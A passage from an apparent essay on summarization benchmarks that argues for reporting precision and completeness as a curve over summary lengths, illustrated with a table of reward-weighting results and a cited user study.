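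The case for faithfulness seems stronger when readers can easily return to the source, and the case for completeness seems stronger when the summary replaces it. But neither position determines the ranking by itself. Someone who puts faithfulness first might set *c* at 4, but B would still win, because the terse model, A, wins only if an error is worse than eight missing key facts.

Equal weight is also ambiguous. F1 weights the two percentages equally and ranks C first. If each error and each omission instead counts as one fault, B ranks first with 5 faults, against 6 for C and 12 for A.

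### Both scores as a curve

Publishing precision and completeness as separate scores avoids imposing one weighting on every reader. If one model scores higher on both, it ranks higher under any weighting. Otherwise, readers can decide for themselves how much an error matters relative to an omission.

A single pair of scores per model is still not enough, because it measures the model at only one level of detail. Suppose C, when asked to be cautious, dropped eight claims, including four of its five errors, and lost two key facts as a result. It would then have a precision of 97% and a completeness of 85%, better than B on both. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes a related point about training, where each fixed penalty for errors represents only one possible balance between answering more and being right more often.

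Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide an example of such a curve in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter model several times to answer questions from memory, varying how much the training rewarded covering a checklist of facts and how much it rewarded general truthfulness. The remaining weight went to accuracy on the checklist. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1.

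| Weight on coverage | Weight on truthfulness | Precision | Recall | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 42.4% | 67.8% | 0.508 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 49.0% | 69.5% | 0.545 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 55.2% | 68.1% | 0.568 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 67.9% | 43.4% | 0.464 |
| 0 | 1 | 72.4% | 36.9% | 0.422 |

The curve has a sharp bend, although the paper describes a steady trade-off. Over the first three rows, precision rises by 13 points and recall hardly changes. As precision rises another 13 points, recall falls by 25. F1@32 is highest in the third row, while F0.5, calculated from the average precision and recall, would be highest in the fourth. The best F1 alone doesn't show how much more accuracy was available or how much recall would be lost to get it.

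People seem to want different balances for different purposes. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) reports a survey of 200 people, who tended to prefer search engines for high-stakes questions and language models for lower-stakes research. The researchers then compared answers ranging from plain quotations to free synthesis. As answers moved toward synthesis, raters found them up to 200% more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half and checking took up to three times as long. The researchers recommend different points on that range for different applications. They studied a trade-off between usefulness and ease of checking, but the same reasoning applies to accuracy and completeness.

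A curve with five lengths needs five times as many summaries and verdicts as a single score, though the list of key facts can stay the same. Developers could tune their models to the tested lengths, but changing the lengths each round can discourage this. Where two models' curves cross, neither model wins overall, and the benchmark has to report the range of error penalties over which each one leads.
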